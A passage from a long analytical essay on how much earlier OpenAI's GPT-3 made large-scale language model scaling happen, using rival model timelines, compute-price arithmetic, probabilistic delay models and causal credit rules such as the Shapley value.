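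But the rivals increased model size by smaller factors. Nvidia's model was about five times the size of GPT-2, Google's was 1.4 times the size of Nvidia's, and Microsoft's was 1.5 times the size of Google's. GPT-3 was ten times the size of Microsoft's. A company can be fairly sure of the result when it enlarges a model by half, but nobody had experience with a dense language model ten times larger than the previous record. Nvidia's largest model also followed the design of GPT-2, so the rivals' work wasn't independent of OpenAI's.

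### Why sparse models look larger than they are

On parameter counts alone, Google had nearly matched GPT-3 three years early. The comparison is misleading because of how a mixture-of-experts model works.

Shazeer's team inserted a layer containing up to thousands of small networks, called experts, into a larger language model. For each word, another small network, the gate, chooses a few experts and gives each of them a weight. The layer's output is

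y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

where x is the input, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and Gᵢ(x) is its weight. The gate sets all but a few weights to exactly zero, and the computer skips those experts. In one version with 4,096 experts, only four worked on any given word. Adding experts therefore adds parameters with almost no extra computation.

Shazeer and colleagues compared three sparse models with the best previously published dense model on the same collection of news text. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty. A model with a perplexity of 30 is as unsure as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words, so lower is better.

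| Model | Parameters | Operations per word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier dense model | 151 million | 151 million | 34.7 |
| Sparse, low budget | 4.30 billion | 8.9 million | 34.1 |
| Sparse, medium budget | 4.31 billion | 33.8 million | 31.3 |
| Sparse, high budget | 4.37 billion | 142.7 million | 28.0 |

The dense model does one operation (here, a multiplication and an addition) for each parameter, while the low-budget sparse model does about one for every 480. The three sparse models are almost the same size, but the high-budget one predicts much better than the low-budget one, largely because it does sixteen times as much computation per word.

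The additional parameters helped, but a sparse parameter adds much less than a dense one. When the team held computation at about 8 million operations per word, the model with 4,096 experts had a perplexity 24 per cent lower than a model with four. GPT-3 does about 175 billion operations for each word fragment, roughly 1,200 times as many as the model in the table that used the most computation. This is why Branwen set GShard aside when he looked for rivals to GPT-3, commenting that models with billions of sparse parameters had always been cheap and easy to train.

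Google's aim was also different. Shazeer's team wanted larger models without a matching rise in computation, because it thought advances in computing fell short of what ordinary large models would need. A laboratory that makes the scaling bet decides to pay for that computation. Still, one passage of the 2017 paper is strong evidence that someone at Google thought this way. The team's stated goal was to train "a trillion-parameter model on a trillion-word corpus", which it said should be possible with more hardware. That was more text than OpenAI used three years later to train GPT-3, which was 300 billion word fragments.

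### What OpenAI risked on GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-2 was a modest project by comparison. OpenAI wanted to know whether a model that had learned only to predict web text could do other tasks with no further training. David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI, helped Radford finish the paper. In a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he recalled that the section describing the model was about a paragraph long because the model was a standard transformer. He and Radford expected senior figures in the field to complain that the work contained nothing new.

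The results gave sceptics reasons to doubt scaling. GPT-2 got only 4 per cent on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3. OpenAI never published GPT-2's training compute, but it later trained a model of similar size, with 1.3 billion parameters, alongside GPT-3. Training that model took about 27 petaflop/s-days, by the usual estimate of six operations for each parameter and each word fragment of training text. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day.

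GPT-3 took about 3,640, or 135 times as much. Branwen puts the cost of the training run at roughly $5 million, based on an estimate that used list prices for rented computers. A large customer would have paid less, but the figure leaves out staff and earlier experiments. A bug left parts of some test questions in GPT-3's training text, and Brown and colleagues explained that retraining the model would have cost too much.

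Earlier models usually needed thousands of extra training examples for each new task. Brown's team hoped that a large enough model could pick up a task from a written instruction and a few examples, with no change to its parameters. GPT-2 had shown a weak form of this ability. Since prediction error fell smoothly with size, they thought it "plausible" that the ability would also grow. They tested this by training eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

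Other researchers had just argued in print that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Their evidence came from LAMBADA, a test in which a model reads a passage and supplies the last word. Going from Nvidia's 8 billion parameters to Microsoft's 17 billion had raised the score by only 1.5 points. GPT-3 then raised the record from 68 per cent to 76, and to 86 when it saw a few examples first. Even so, it did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implied another. Brown and colleagues, who had bet on scaling with GPT-3, themselves wrote that simply scaling up text prediction was likely to hit limits and that other methods would probably have to supplement it.

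Money and machines can't explain why OpenAI did this first. In 2017, DeepMind used 1,860 petaflop/s-days to train its Go-playing program, AlphaGo Zero, by OpenAI's estimate, or about half of what GPT-3 took. DeepMind was willing to pay for computation on that scale for a board game with a clear measure of success.

### Microsoft's billion dollars

OpenAI was a charity until 2019, when it set up a company that could take investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on part of a cluster that Microsoft provided.

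Luan described the last pitch meeting to Latent Space. He flew to Seattle with Altman and OpenAI's finance chief to meet Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and two of his senior colleagues. Luan presented the research plans and demonstrated a slightly larger version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had finished only a day or two before. He had rehearsed some examples, but the executives could type whatever they liked, and worrying about that kept him up all night.

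Competition also motivated Microsoft. Andrews quotes a 2019 email from its technology chief, Kevin Scott, to Nadella and Bill Gates, which became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott wrote that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale", counting both Google and OpenAI as competition. He said he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" of the approach earlier. Nadella replied that this was why he wanted "to do this". But Nadella remembers Gates telling him he was going to burn the billion dollars.

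At least one large company therefore believed it was losing a race to scale before OpenAI published its scaling laws or built GPT-3. That weakens the claim that those two publications started the race, but it doesn't absolve OpenAI, because its earlier models had helped to alarm Scott. Microsoft researchers published Turing-NLG in February 2020, but the company left the attempt at a much larger model to OpenAI.

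### Whether Google and DeepMind believed in it

Branwen argued in 2020 that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, money and staff to build GPT-3 but did not build it because they lacked the conviction of Sutskever and Amodei.

He thought Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on a speculative idea, and that it built sparse models such as GShard mostly because it expected to use something like them in Google Translate. He argued that DeepMind held a "weak scaling hypothesis", under which it expected to reach human-level AI by working out the brain's abilities one module at a time. Each module might need a great deal of computation, but researchers would have to invent it first. On this theory, compute helps researchers find the right algorithms, which is close to what Sutskever had told Musk in July 2017.

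OpenAI, by contrast, was behaving like a start-up that believes it knows an important secret. Branwen added that OpenAI had little to lose, because it could never have beaten DeepMind with DeepMind's own methods. If scaling failed, it would be a minor laboratory, as it would have been anyway.

This last point undermines the rest of his argument. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind both gave scaling a 50 per cent chance of working, the figure Amodei remembers giving it for language models in 2019. OpenAI had few good alternatives and should have taken the gamble. DeepMind had a well-funded programme that seemed to be working and could reasonably have waited. They would have acted differently even though they agreed about scaling.

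Branwen judged the laboratories from outside, by the models they published and the disdain for scaling that he saw among researchers on Twitter. He also noted that by late October 2020, five months after GPT-3, nobody else had announced a dense model larger than Microsoft's, which had 17 billion parameters. But a laboratory that became convinced by GPT-3 in June would still have needed months to plan a model, find the machines and train it, and might not have announced it at once. Both laboratories did later build dense models larger than GPT-3.

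For Google Brain, the best counter-evidence is Shazeer's goal of a trillion-parameter model. Luan, who left OpenAI for Google and led its work on large language models for about a year, supports this. He told Latent Space that he woke up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3 because he assumed Shazeer would get there first. Google had the compute and the people who had invented the transformer, and Shazeer had already given a talk about his goal.

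At Google, Luan found that the company's system for allocating chips had prevented this. Each Brain researcher received credits to buy computing time on an internal market, where the price rose with demand. Anyone who wanted to train a giant model had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. Luan thinks Google would have "destroyed" OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half of its chips.

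If he is right, Branwen confused the views of an organisation with those of its members. Some people at Google wanted to make the bet, but nobody who could reassign the chips did so. This kind of market suits an organisation that wants many small discoveries, but it makes a single very large project almost impossible unless a manager overrules it. Google's managers could have overruled it, so the fact that they didn't is still some evidence that they weren't convinced.

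Luan's account has weaknesses. He gave it in 2024, when he was running an AI company of his own, and it makes the strategy he says he pushed at OpenAI look good. He was also at OpenAI while it built GPT-3, so he didn't see how Google made its decisions during those months. But he had worked at both companies, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how close Google came.

He also gives a motive for OpenAI's strategy unrelated to safety. When he arrived, the laboratory needed to offer recruits something better than a smaller Google Brain in a more convenient city. So he pressed for "giant swings and bets" on a few large results, whether or not the methods were new. He credits Sutskever with constantly telling colleagues that data centres would cover the world. Even then, he says, it took results to make clear that OpenAI had to go in this direction.

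The evidence about DeepMind is thinner. Andrews notes that Shane Legg, one of its founders, said in 2011 that human-level AI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. Branwen thought Legg probably still expected growing compute to produce it. He attributed the module-by-module view mainly to Hassabis, who has continued to say that AI needs further breakthroughs. Hassabis's statements are consistent with Branwen's account of DeepMind, but we can't infer from them how many people there would have backed a GPT-3.

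### How a doubtful result became obvious

Branwen took up the subject again in May 2022, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, and described how opinion about GPT-3 had changed. When the GPT-3 paper appeared, the usual reaction was disappointment, because OpenAI had trained a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks. Half a year later, after people had tried the model and the paper had won an award, researchers said they had predicted it all along. By 2022 they took it for granted that a larger model with more data does better and found the paper boring, though there had never been a period when most people thought it was right and important.

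He is a partisan of scaling, and he mocks a composite opponent without naming anyone who held all three views. Some people who called the result obvious in 2022 may never have called it disappointing. His own record is mixed. He admitted in 2020 that he had expected GPT-3 to be smaller, because he thought the results from T5, Turing-NLG and others showed the curve starting to bend. He also doubted then that GPT-3 would set off an arms race. In 2022 he predicted that the big technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly, and he has since marked this as his most important mistake. Unlike most people in this dispute, he has let readers check what he believed at the time by leaving the old text in place.

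Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after an event, that one saw it coming. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of Richard Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. After the visits, they asked the students to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher chances than they had to outcomes they believed had happened. A researcher who remembers always having expected scaling to work could be making the same mistake without lying.

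A history can mislead even when everyone remembers events perfectly. Suppose that in 2018 a hundred researchers had each published a prediction of the next big advance, split evenly among ten ideas. Whichever idea succeeded, ten people would have predicted it. A historian who looked up only those ten would conclude that the experts had known which idea would succeed.

Andrews comes close to this. He argues that insiders had "mathematical proof that scaling worked" years before ChatGPT, and that the evidence was public all along. The scaling laws were fitted curves rather than proofs, and they predicted a model's error, not its usefulness. He also takes the fact that all eight inventors of the transformer left Google as a sign that they understood what they had built and bet their careers on it. But by his own account, one left to start a company that designs RNA molecules, and another co-founded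 NEAR Protocol, a blockchain project. His article also contains good evidence against its thesis, since Gates and, for a time, Scott were about as well informed as anyone could be and still thought the approach was a mistake.

Statements from before May 2020 are a better guide, provided they include those that turned out wrong. They show that many researchers expected larger models to do better, some thought the gains were running out, and a few, at Google as well as OpenAI, wanted to scale much further. The sceptics' paper on LAMBADA is particularly useful because the sceptics knew about the large models of early 2020 and still advised against building bigger ones. Branwen thought scaling was still a minority view in 2022, after several laboratories had built their own versions of GPT-3.

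## Estimating how much later scaling would have come

Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who worked on language models, told the researcher Ben Cottier that somebody else would "inevitably" have reached GPT-3's scale. Turc added that it was impossible to make an educated guess about when. People who say that scaling would have happened anyway usually don't estimate how much later it would have come.

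We want to estimate the time advanced, which is how much earlier something happened because of a given contributor. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. If an equivalent would have appeared in May 2021 without OpenAI, then OpenAI advanced it by a year. Calling GPT-3 inevitable implies that an equivalent would have appeared eventually, but not how much later.

The delay also depends on whether one removes certain researchers or all of OpenAI, and when. Without the five future founders of Anthropic, OpenAI would still have had Sutskever, Radford and Microsoft's billion dollars, so it is the most likely to have done similar work. Removing the whole company leaves only its rivals. Removing it at the start of 2020 leaves GPT-2, whose design Nvidia had already borrowed, while removing it in 2017 also removes GPT-2. Unless stated otherwise, the estimates below assume that OpenAI built GPT-2 but not GPT-3,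 and they are for how much later a dense language model with roughly GPT-3's abilities would have appeared.

A delay to GPT-3 might have led to a shorter delay in later systems. Chips would have kept improving, so a laboratory that started two years late could have trained a bigger first model for the same money and made up some of the lost time. But much of the later spending on chips and data centres came from investors convinced by GPT-3 and its successors.

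### How long rivals took to match GPT-3

The simplest method is to look at when other groups built models comparable to GPT-3. The Last Week in AI newsletter article *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* gives the sizes of several early followers, and *LLMs Tracker* (2023), a list compiled by the American policy institute SCSP, gives dates for the first three.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Announced | Months after GPT-3 |
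|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, China | 200 billion | April 2021 | 11 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 billion | May 2021 | 12 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 billion | August 2021 | 15 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia, US | 530 billion | October 2021 | 17 |
| Gopher | DeepMind, UK | 280 billion | December 2021 | 19 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to a model's quality, as Last Week in AI points out. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3 but trained on only about 40 billion word fragments, so it used about a sixth of GPT-3's compute and was almost certainly weaker. Estimates of HyperCLOVA's training compute differ by more than a factor of ten. It may have matched GPT-3 in Korean or fallen well short.

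The order also changes if one counts from the end of training. In the most detailed study of these models, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2022, Cottier found that DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, only seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and then kept it private for a year. Gopher was therefore probably the first model to beat GPT-3, although it was the last in the table to be announced.

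None of these lags measures how much later scaling would have come without GPT-3, mainly because most of the followers started after reading the GPT-3 paper and already knew that a very large model would work. Naver, for example, installed its supercomputer in October 2020, five months after the paper came out. Building the model can be quick. Meta's project to copy GPT-3 produced a trained model, OPT-175B, in about 78 days, 33 of them spent on training. Meta had better chips than OpenAI had used and free software from Nvidia for spreading a model across many processors. Most of a typical follower's lag was therefore spent deciding to build the model, finding the machines and preparing to publish. Without GPT-3, the decision would have taken longer, so in this respect the lags underestimate the delay.

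In other respects, the lags between GPT-3 and similar models overstate how much later scaling would have come. A laboratory that has been beaten to a model has little reason to release the same one, and may spend extra months on a larger one or one in another language. Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, and Rethink Priorities counts it as the first successful attempt to deliberately copy GPT-3. This took 23 months partly because few groups wanted a copy when they could use the original through OpenAI.

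Gopher is the most informative case because DeepMind began the work before GPT-3 appeared. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that soon after he arrived, people were scaling up language models to use in research on aligning AI with human intentions. He said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". So the project most likely to have taken GPT-3's place was already under way, and it too grew partly out of work on safety. But it wasn't fully independent of OpenAI, because one of the senior people involved had come from there. Nobody has published how large a model DeepMind was planning before May 2020.

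### When the experiment would have become cheap

Another approach ignores what rivals believed and asks when falling prices would have made the experiment affordable for people with no special faith in it. Let C be the cost in 2020, B the most that a laboratory would risk on an ordinary experiment, and h the time in which the price of computation halves. Then

wait = h × log₂(C/B)

because each halving brings the cost one step closer to the budget. Rethink Priorities puts the cost of GPT-3's final training run at about $12 million, with a range of $5 million to $33 million. For OPT-175B, two years later, it gives $1.7 million. That is a sevenfold fall, or a halving every eight and a half months, but much of it came from a single new generation of Nvidia chips. A halving every two years is a more cautious assumption.

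| Sum the laboratory would risk | Wait if the price halves every 8.5 months | Wait if it halves every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 1.4 years | 4 years |
| $1 million | 2.5 years | 7 years |
| $100,000 | 5 years | 14 years |

Public research money did reach the top row. French state agencies gave about $3 million worth of computing time to BLOOM, an open model that a large international collaboration finished in July 2022. But GPT-3 had already shown that such a model worked, and the agencies might have refused without it.

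The method's weakness is that B depends as much on how strongly a company believes in scaling as on how much money it has. Google's January 2020 chatbot, Meena, had only 2.6 billion parameters, but Google trained it for so long that it used about a third as much compute as GPT-3. In 2016, Google had used several hundred times as much compute on a translation system as was usual at the time. Google could clearly have paid for GPT-3 in 2020, so the method gives a wait close to zero if B is Google's budget.

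Prices are more useful for finding an upper limit on the delay. Suppose Google never came to believe in scaling and would spend no more on a larger language model than it had spent on Meena. GPT-3 used about 2.8 times as much compute as Meena, so the price of compute would have had to halve about one and a half times. Even at the slow rate of price decline, Google could have afforded a GPT-3 on its Meena budget within about three years. It would still have needed a reason to train a bigger model rather than train a small one for longer. But by then a single curious team could have tried it without asking 20 colleagues to give up their chips.

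### Giving each rival a yearly chance

A third approach treats the bet as something that each capable group might make at any time, as if each had a small chance every month. Say that a group makes the bet at a rate of λ a year, and that n groups act independently. Their rates add up, so the average wait for the first of them is

1/(nλ)

and the chance that nobody has made the bet after t years is e^(−nλt). With three groups and a rate of 0.2 each, the combined rate is 0.6 a year and the average wait is 1.67 years, or 20 months. With one group it is five years. The difference between a short delay and a long one can therefore come down to whether Google Brain, DeepMind and the Microsoft–Nvidia partnership count as three candidates or one.

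Adding up the rates is valid only if each group's reluctance was independent of the others'. But in 2020, if doubts were strong at one laboratory, they were probably strong at the others. Researchers at all of them read the same papers, saw the same small gain from Microsoft's model (which was twice the size of Nvidia's), and submitted their work to reviewers who wanted new ideas.

Suppose the doubts are equally likely to be strong, giving each group a rate of only 0.05, or weak, giving each a rate of 0.35. The average rate is still 0.2. With three groups, the average wait is a little under a year if the doubts are weak and almost seven years if they are strong.

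| Rivals | Average wait | Even chance of a bet within | Chance of no bet after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent groups | 20 months | 14 months | 5% |
| Three groups that share their doubts | 46 months | 18 months | 24% |
| One group | 60 months | 42 months | 37% |

Shared doubts among laboratories barely change the typical delay, but they make a very long one almost five times as likely. A fourth or fifth laboratory therefore gives little protection against a long delay if it would hesitate for the same reasons as the first three.

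The rate of 0.2 is only an illustration, and there is too little historical evidence to estimate it precisely. Suppose that four groups, including OpenAI, had the means to make the bet for two years before GPT-3. One bet in eight group-years is a rate of 0.125, at which the first of the three rivals would have made the bet after 2.7 years on average. But a single event is statistically compatible with rates from almost zero to about 0.7.

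The rate was probably also rising, because compute was getting cheaper and each larger language model gave sceptics more evidence that scaling worked. A rising rate mostly shortens the long delays. If the rate starts at 0.2 per year and doubles every year, the time until a lone group is more likely than not to have acted falls from 42 months to 21. For three independent groups, it falls only from 14 months to 10.

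By the same arithmetic, removing five people would delay scaling less than removing all of OpenAI. If the rest of OpenAI would have made the bet at a rate of 0.5 a year, because its leaders already wanted far more compute and had little to lose, the combined rate rises from 0.6 to 1.1 and the average wait falls from 20 months to 11. The 0.5 is a guess, and someone who thinks Amodei alone persuaded the company to spend half its compute on one model should use a much lower figure.

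### Whether a handful of years is a long time

In August 2020, Branwen argued about how long scaling would have been delayed without OpenAI with other members of an internet forum popular with people who work on AI safety. One member had taken his account of OpenAI's rivals to imply that nobody else would have built much larger models for years. Another thought this exaggerated, saying that Nvidia had trained an 8-billion-parameter model almost as an afterthought and that Microsoft seemed to have built its 17-billion-parameter one mainly to test some software. Such companies had reason to keep going even without a theory of intelligence, because bigger models gave them better products. In this member's view, OpenAI's belief in scaling allowed it to jump ahead, but the others would have got there "one paper at a time", a handful of years later at most.

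Between September 2019 and February 2020, the largest dense model outside OpenAI grew from 8 billion parameters to 17 billion, doubling in a little under five months. At that pace, rivals would have reached GPT-3's size of 175 billion parameters around June 2021, roughly a year after GPT-3. This estimate is based on only five months and three models, all of which followed GPT-2. It also assumes that companies would have kept paying for ever larger increases in size, although the gains from the last one had been disappointing.

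Branwen agreed that scaling would come eventually, but replied that the details mattered. He proposed that a bold experiment happens only when the resources and fanaticism of the people behind it are together large enough. Since very few researchers are fanatics, he argued, compute had to become extremely cheap before anyone bothered. The 2012 ImageNet winner ran on about $1,000 of hardware. Many companies could have paid for something like it years earlier and gained a commercial advantage, but they didn't.

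Applying a $1,000 threshold literally to GPT-3 would mean waiting ten years at the fast rate of price decline and 27 at the slow one, though Branwen wasn't predicting that. His opponent reasonably answered that neural networks had few successes in 2012, which made it hard to be fanatical about them, but that the whole field had seen results by 2020.

Branwen and his opponent disagreed less about the length of the delay than about its importance. Branwen pointed out that some people expected human-level AI by about 2028, in which case a few years would be a large part of the remaining time and would decide which organisation got there first. His opponent agreed that the delay would decide who got there first, but doubted that it was long enough to make a real difference to AI safety research. The opponent would rather OpenAI reached advanced AI in 2024 than somebody else in 2026.

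A two-year delay may determine who leads in AI without much changing how much safety research gets done. Its effect on safety depends partly on what researchers would have done with the time. In 2020 they had only weak language models to study, so two more years without GPT-3 might have helped them less than a two-year delay later, when they would have had better models to experiment on. A critic can answer that time spent recruiting people, writing laws and agreeing on standards is useful however capable the models are.

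### Cottier's six months

Cottier is one of the few people to have estimated the delay. He spent about 500 hours on case studies of nine language models and consulted around 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Rethink Priorities reports his estimate that if OpenAI had not published its papers, it would have taken about six months for anyone else to discover either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it. His 90 per cent interval is one to 18 months.

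He began by asking when an informed observer in early 2020 would have expected a model trained with as much compute as GPT-3, and combined three answers:

- He extended several trend lines for the training compute of notable AI systems. They reached GPT-3's level between nine months and more than six years late, and his weighted average was about 25 months. He gave this a weight of 30 per cent.
- He observed that the most ambitious systems often use ten times more compute than the trend. A model of that kind was due in July 2020, just two months after GPT-3. This received a weight of 50 per cent.
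- A researcher who had trained large language models told him that GPT-3 probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. This received the remaining 20 per cent.

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months. Cottier then lowered his estimate to six months, partly because Turc told him GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising, and partly because interest in language models had been growing since 2018 faster than the trend lines reflected. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about Google's and DeepMind's plans.

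The result is very sensitive to the two-month figure, which he got by looking at a graph. Without it, the remaining two answers average about 20 months. The trend lines also include OpenAI's own earlier models, so they can't fully represent a world in which OpenAI did less. And compute trends measure how much computation goes into training, not what kind of model it produces. Google had already trained Meena with about a third as much compute as GPT-3, without building anything like GPT-3.

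Cottier also argued against the idea that a rival was about to announce a model like GPT-3. If another laboratory had already trained one by May 2020, it would probably have made some changes and published within six months rather than waste an investment of millions of dollars, and nobody did. But DeepMind kept Gopher to itself for a year after training it, so a rival's silence over six months is weak evidence that it had no such model.

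The study has other limits, most of which Cottier acknowledges. He warns that many of his main conclusions rest on logic and intuition rather than hard evidence. He finished in 2022, before ChatGPT made the extent of commercial demand clear. Jack Clark, one of the five people whose importance is in dispute, was among the many who commented on drafts, though nothing suggests that his comments affected the estimate.

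More recently, Clark, Roose, Luan and others have tended to discuss the delay without estimating its length. Luan expected Google to finish first, which implies a short delay, but even without OpenAI, Google's internal market for chips would have hindered it.

### Discovery, publication and access

Cottier uses the same six-month figure for how long someone else would have taken to discover what OpenAI had found and for how much knowledge of GPT-3 sped up work on language models at DeepMind and Google. These two quantities can differ because a company can make a discovery and keep it secret. OpenAI took several separate steps between 2019 and the summer of 2020, and each could have affected the timing differently.

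Finding the scaling laws helped OpenAI first. If the laws helped persuade the company to train GPT-3, as Anthropic says they did, then GPT-3 came sooner because of them, whether or not anyone outside the company saw the results. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, three months before the scaling-law paper came out. He has little confidence in that date, but if it is right, DeepMind was 14 months behind OpenAI rather than seven.

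Publishing the scaling laws in January 2020 gave OpenAI's rivals the same argument for scaling up. A well-equipped laboratory might just have managed to prepare, train and announce a large model in the four months before GPT-3 appeared, but none did. Though four months is too short to prove that the paper had no effect, the lack of announcements suggests that a formula alone didn't cause a rush. The paper more clearly influenced how rivals later designed their models, as several teams made the same mistake about how much text to use.

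The GPT-3 paper of 28 May 2020 was the first public evidence that a model of this size could do useful things. A senior employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that OpenAI held the paper back for months, partly out of concern about advanced AI. Cottier thinks that it could have come out about four months sooner. OpenAI also wrote the paper to avoid hype and published no blog post about it. The employee described the months of delay as "white-knuckling it" for fear that someone else would publish first. Some people at OpenAI clearly believed that a rival was close, though we don't know whether they had any evidence.

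Public interest in GPT-3 rose only after OpenAI let outsiders use the model over the internet. In the six weeks after the paper appeared, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their later peak. They rose sharply in mid-July and peaked between 19 and 25 July, when early users were posting examples on Twitter. Tweets about the model went from almost none to roughly 900 every three hours, and those that got the most attention showed it writing working computer code.

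This is good evidence that access did more than the paper to make GPT-3 famous, but much weaker evidence about decisions inside laboratories, where specialists had read the paper in May and could understand it without explanations on Twitter. Irving's remark about an organisational push doesn't separate the effects of the paper, the publicity and what he and others already knew from OpenAI. But research managers also have to convince executives, and executives who ignored the 75-page paper may have noticed that GPT-3 could write code.

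Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most important factor that sped up similar models, ahead of donated compute and free software. It argues that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and machines, but lacked the insight that such models were useful and that the benefits of scaling were predictable. If so, OpenAI gave its strongest rivals the insight they were missing. OpenAI's published technical details mattered less, since revealing all the training settings saves an imitator about 8 per cent of the compute.

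A critic who is mainly worried about a race should therefore care more about OpenAI's public demonstration that scaling worked than about the discovery itself. If OpenAI had found the scaling laws and trained GPT-3 in secret, it would have had the same lead, but Google and DeepMind would have had to convince themselves that scaling worked. On Cottier's figures, that would have slowed them by around six months. But OpenAI could hardly have kept the secret for long while selling access to the model, and it needed money for the next one. Staff would also have kept moving between labs, as Irving already had.

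### A plausible range

If OpenAI hadn't built GPT-3, a reasonable estimate is that scaling would have come six months to three years later, most likely 12 to 18 months.

The lower end assumes that DeepMind was already working toward a model of about Gopher's size and would have kept nearly the same pace without GPT-3. It also measures the delay up to the day the model finished training, but people elsewhere couldn't have reacted to the model until they knew about it. If DeepMind had kept it private for a year, as it did with Gopher, the public demonstration would have come at least 18 months after GPT-3, even though the model was only six months late.

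The upper end assumes that the main laboratories shared the same doubts, that DeepMind would have stopped at a much smaller model, and that nobody acted until Google could build a GPT-3 for what it had once spent on Meena. The shared-doubts calculation shows that a longer delay is possible, but the sceptics would have had to stay unconvinced while prices fell and language models kept improving, which seems less likely with each additional year. If GPT and GPT-2 had not existed either, the estimate should allow for several more years, because they considerably influenced the large models that rivals built in 2019 and 2020.

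If only the five future founders of Anthropic are missing, the estimated delay should be shorter, perhaps a few months to two years, because the rest of OpenAI would still be the most likely group to do the work. The lower end assumes that Sutskever and Radford would have pushed for a similar model and gotten the compute. The upper end assumes that OpenAI would have spent its compute on games and robots instead, as it might have if nobody had argued so persistently for language.

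Internal documents could narrow these ranges greatly. DeepMind's plans for language models from before 28 May 2020 would be the most valuable, particularly the size of the largest model for which anyone had requested chips. A request for 200 billion parameters would lower the estimate to well under a year, while one for 20 billion would push it towards the upper end. Google's records would show whether Shazeer ever asked for enough chips to train a dense model of GPT-3's size and, if so, who turned him down. At OpenAI, it would help to see the approval document for GPT-3's training run and any other uses the company was considering for the same machines.

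## Dividing credit among many contributors

Knowing exactly how much later GPT-3 would have come without the people involved wouldn't settle how to divide the credit or blame among them. The scaling-law team, Baidu's researchers, the engineers who trained the model and the managers who funded it all contributed, and some of them could have stood in for others. Lawyers, computer scientists and economists have rules for dividing an outcome in such cases, but the rules give different answers even for a tiny example in which nobody disputes the facts.

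### Three rules applied to one example

Suppose demonstrating a large model requires a laboratory willing to spend the money (L) and the insight that the spending will pay off. The insight can come from either of two sources, A or B. All three are present, and the demonstration succeeds.

Under the but-for test, a contributor gets credit only if the outcome would have failed without them. Courts usually start with this test when they decide who caused a harm. The demonstration could not have happened without L, so L gets full credit. If either A or B were missing, the laboratory would still have the other, so neither gets any. This result is awkward because the demonstration needed an insight, yet nobody gets credit for supplying it.

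Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), discussed the same problem in a lopsided election. If a candidate wins 11–0, changing one vote changes nothing, so by the but-for test no voter caused the victory. They proposed measuring how far each voter is from being decisive. A contributor's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that contributor. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides first. The score would then be 6–5, and one more switch would reverse the result, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate really wins 6–5, each supporter has a degree of 1.

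In the laboratory example, L is already decisive, so its degree is 1. A and B each become decisive after one change, the removal of the other, so each has a degree of 1/2.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the third rule in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation. It treats the contributors as arriving one at a time and gives all the credit to whoever completes a working combination. Each contributor's share, called the Shapley value, is their average credit over every possible order of arrival.

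| Order of arrival | Who makes the demonstration possible |
|---|---|
| L, A, B | A |
| L, B, A | B |
| A, L, B | L |
| A, B, L | L |
| B, L, A | L |
| B, A, L | L |

L completes the combination in four of the six orders, so it gets 2/3. A and B get 1/6 each.

### What each rule is good for

The but-for test compares the world with and without a contributor, so it suits someone deciding whether to fund, recruit or stop a single contributor. Estimates of how much sooner a contributor made something happen also rely on it. The test fails under overdetermination, when several causes were each enough to produce the outcome. If the example included a second laboratory that would also have paid, every contributor would have a stand-in. The but-for test would then give nobody any credit for a demonstration that took place, while each of the four would have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and a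 Shapley value of 1/4. So "somebody else would have done it" doesn't show on its own that a group deserves no credit, because that somebody else might have been replaceable too.

The degree of responsibility shows whether a contributor mattered and how many backups there were. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to check whether a system can survive the failure of a part, since any part with a degree of 1 has no backup. The measure also comes fairly close to ordinary judgement. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* describes experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which people judged how responsible each member of a group was for the group's result in a triangle-counting game.

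The measure predicted their answers better than a simple but-for model, according to the same 2017 review. This is evidence about people's intuitions but doesn't show whether they are fair. The degrees also needn't add up to 1 (in the example they add up to 2), so they can't serve as shares of a prize.

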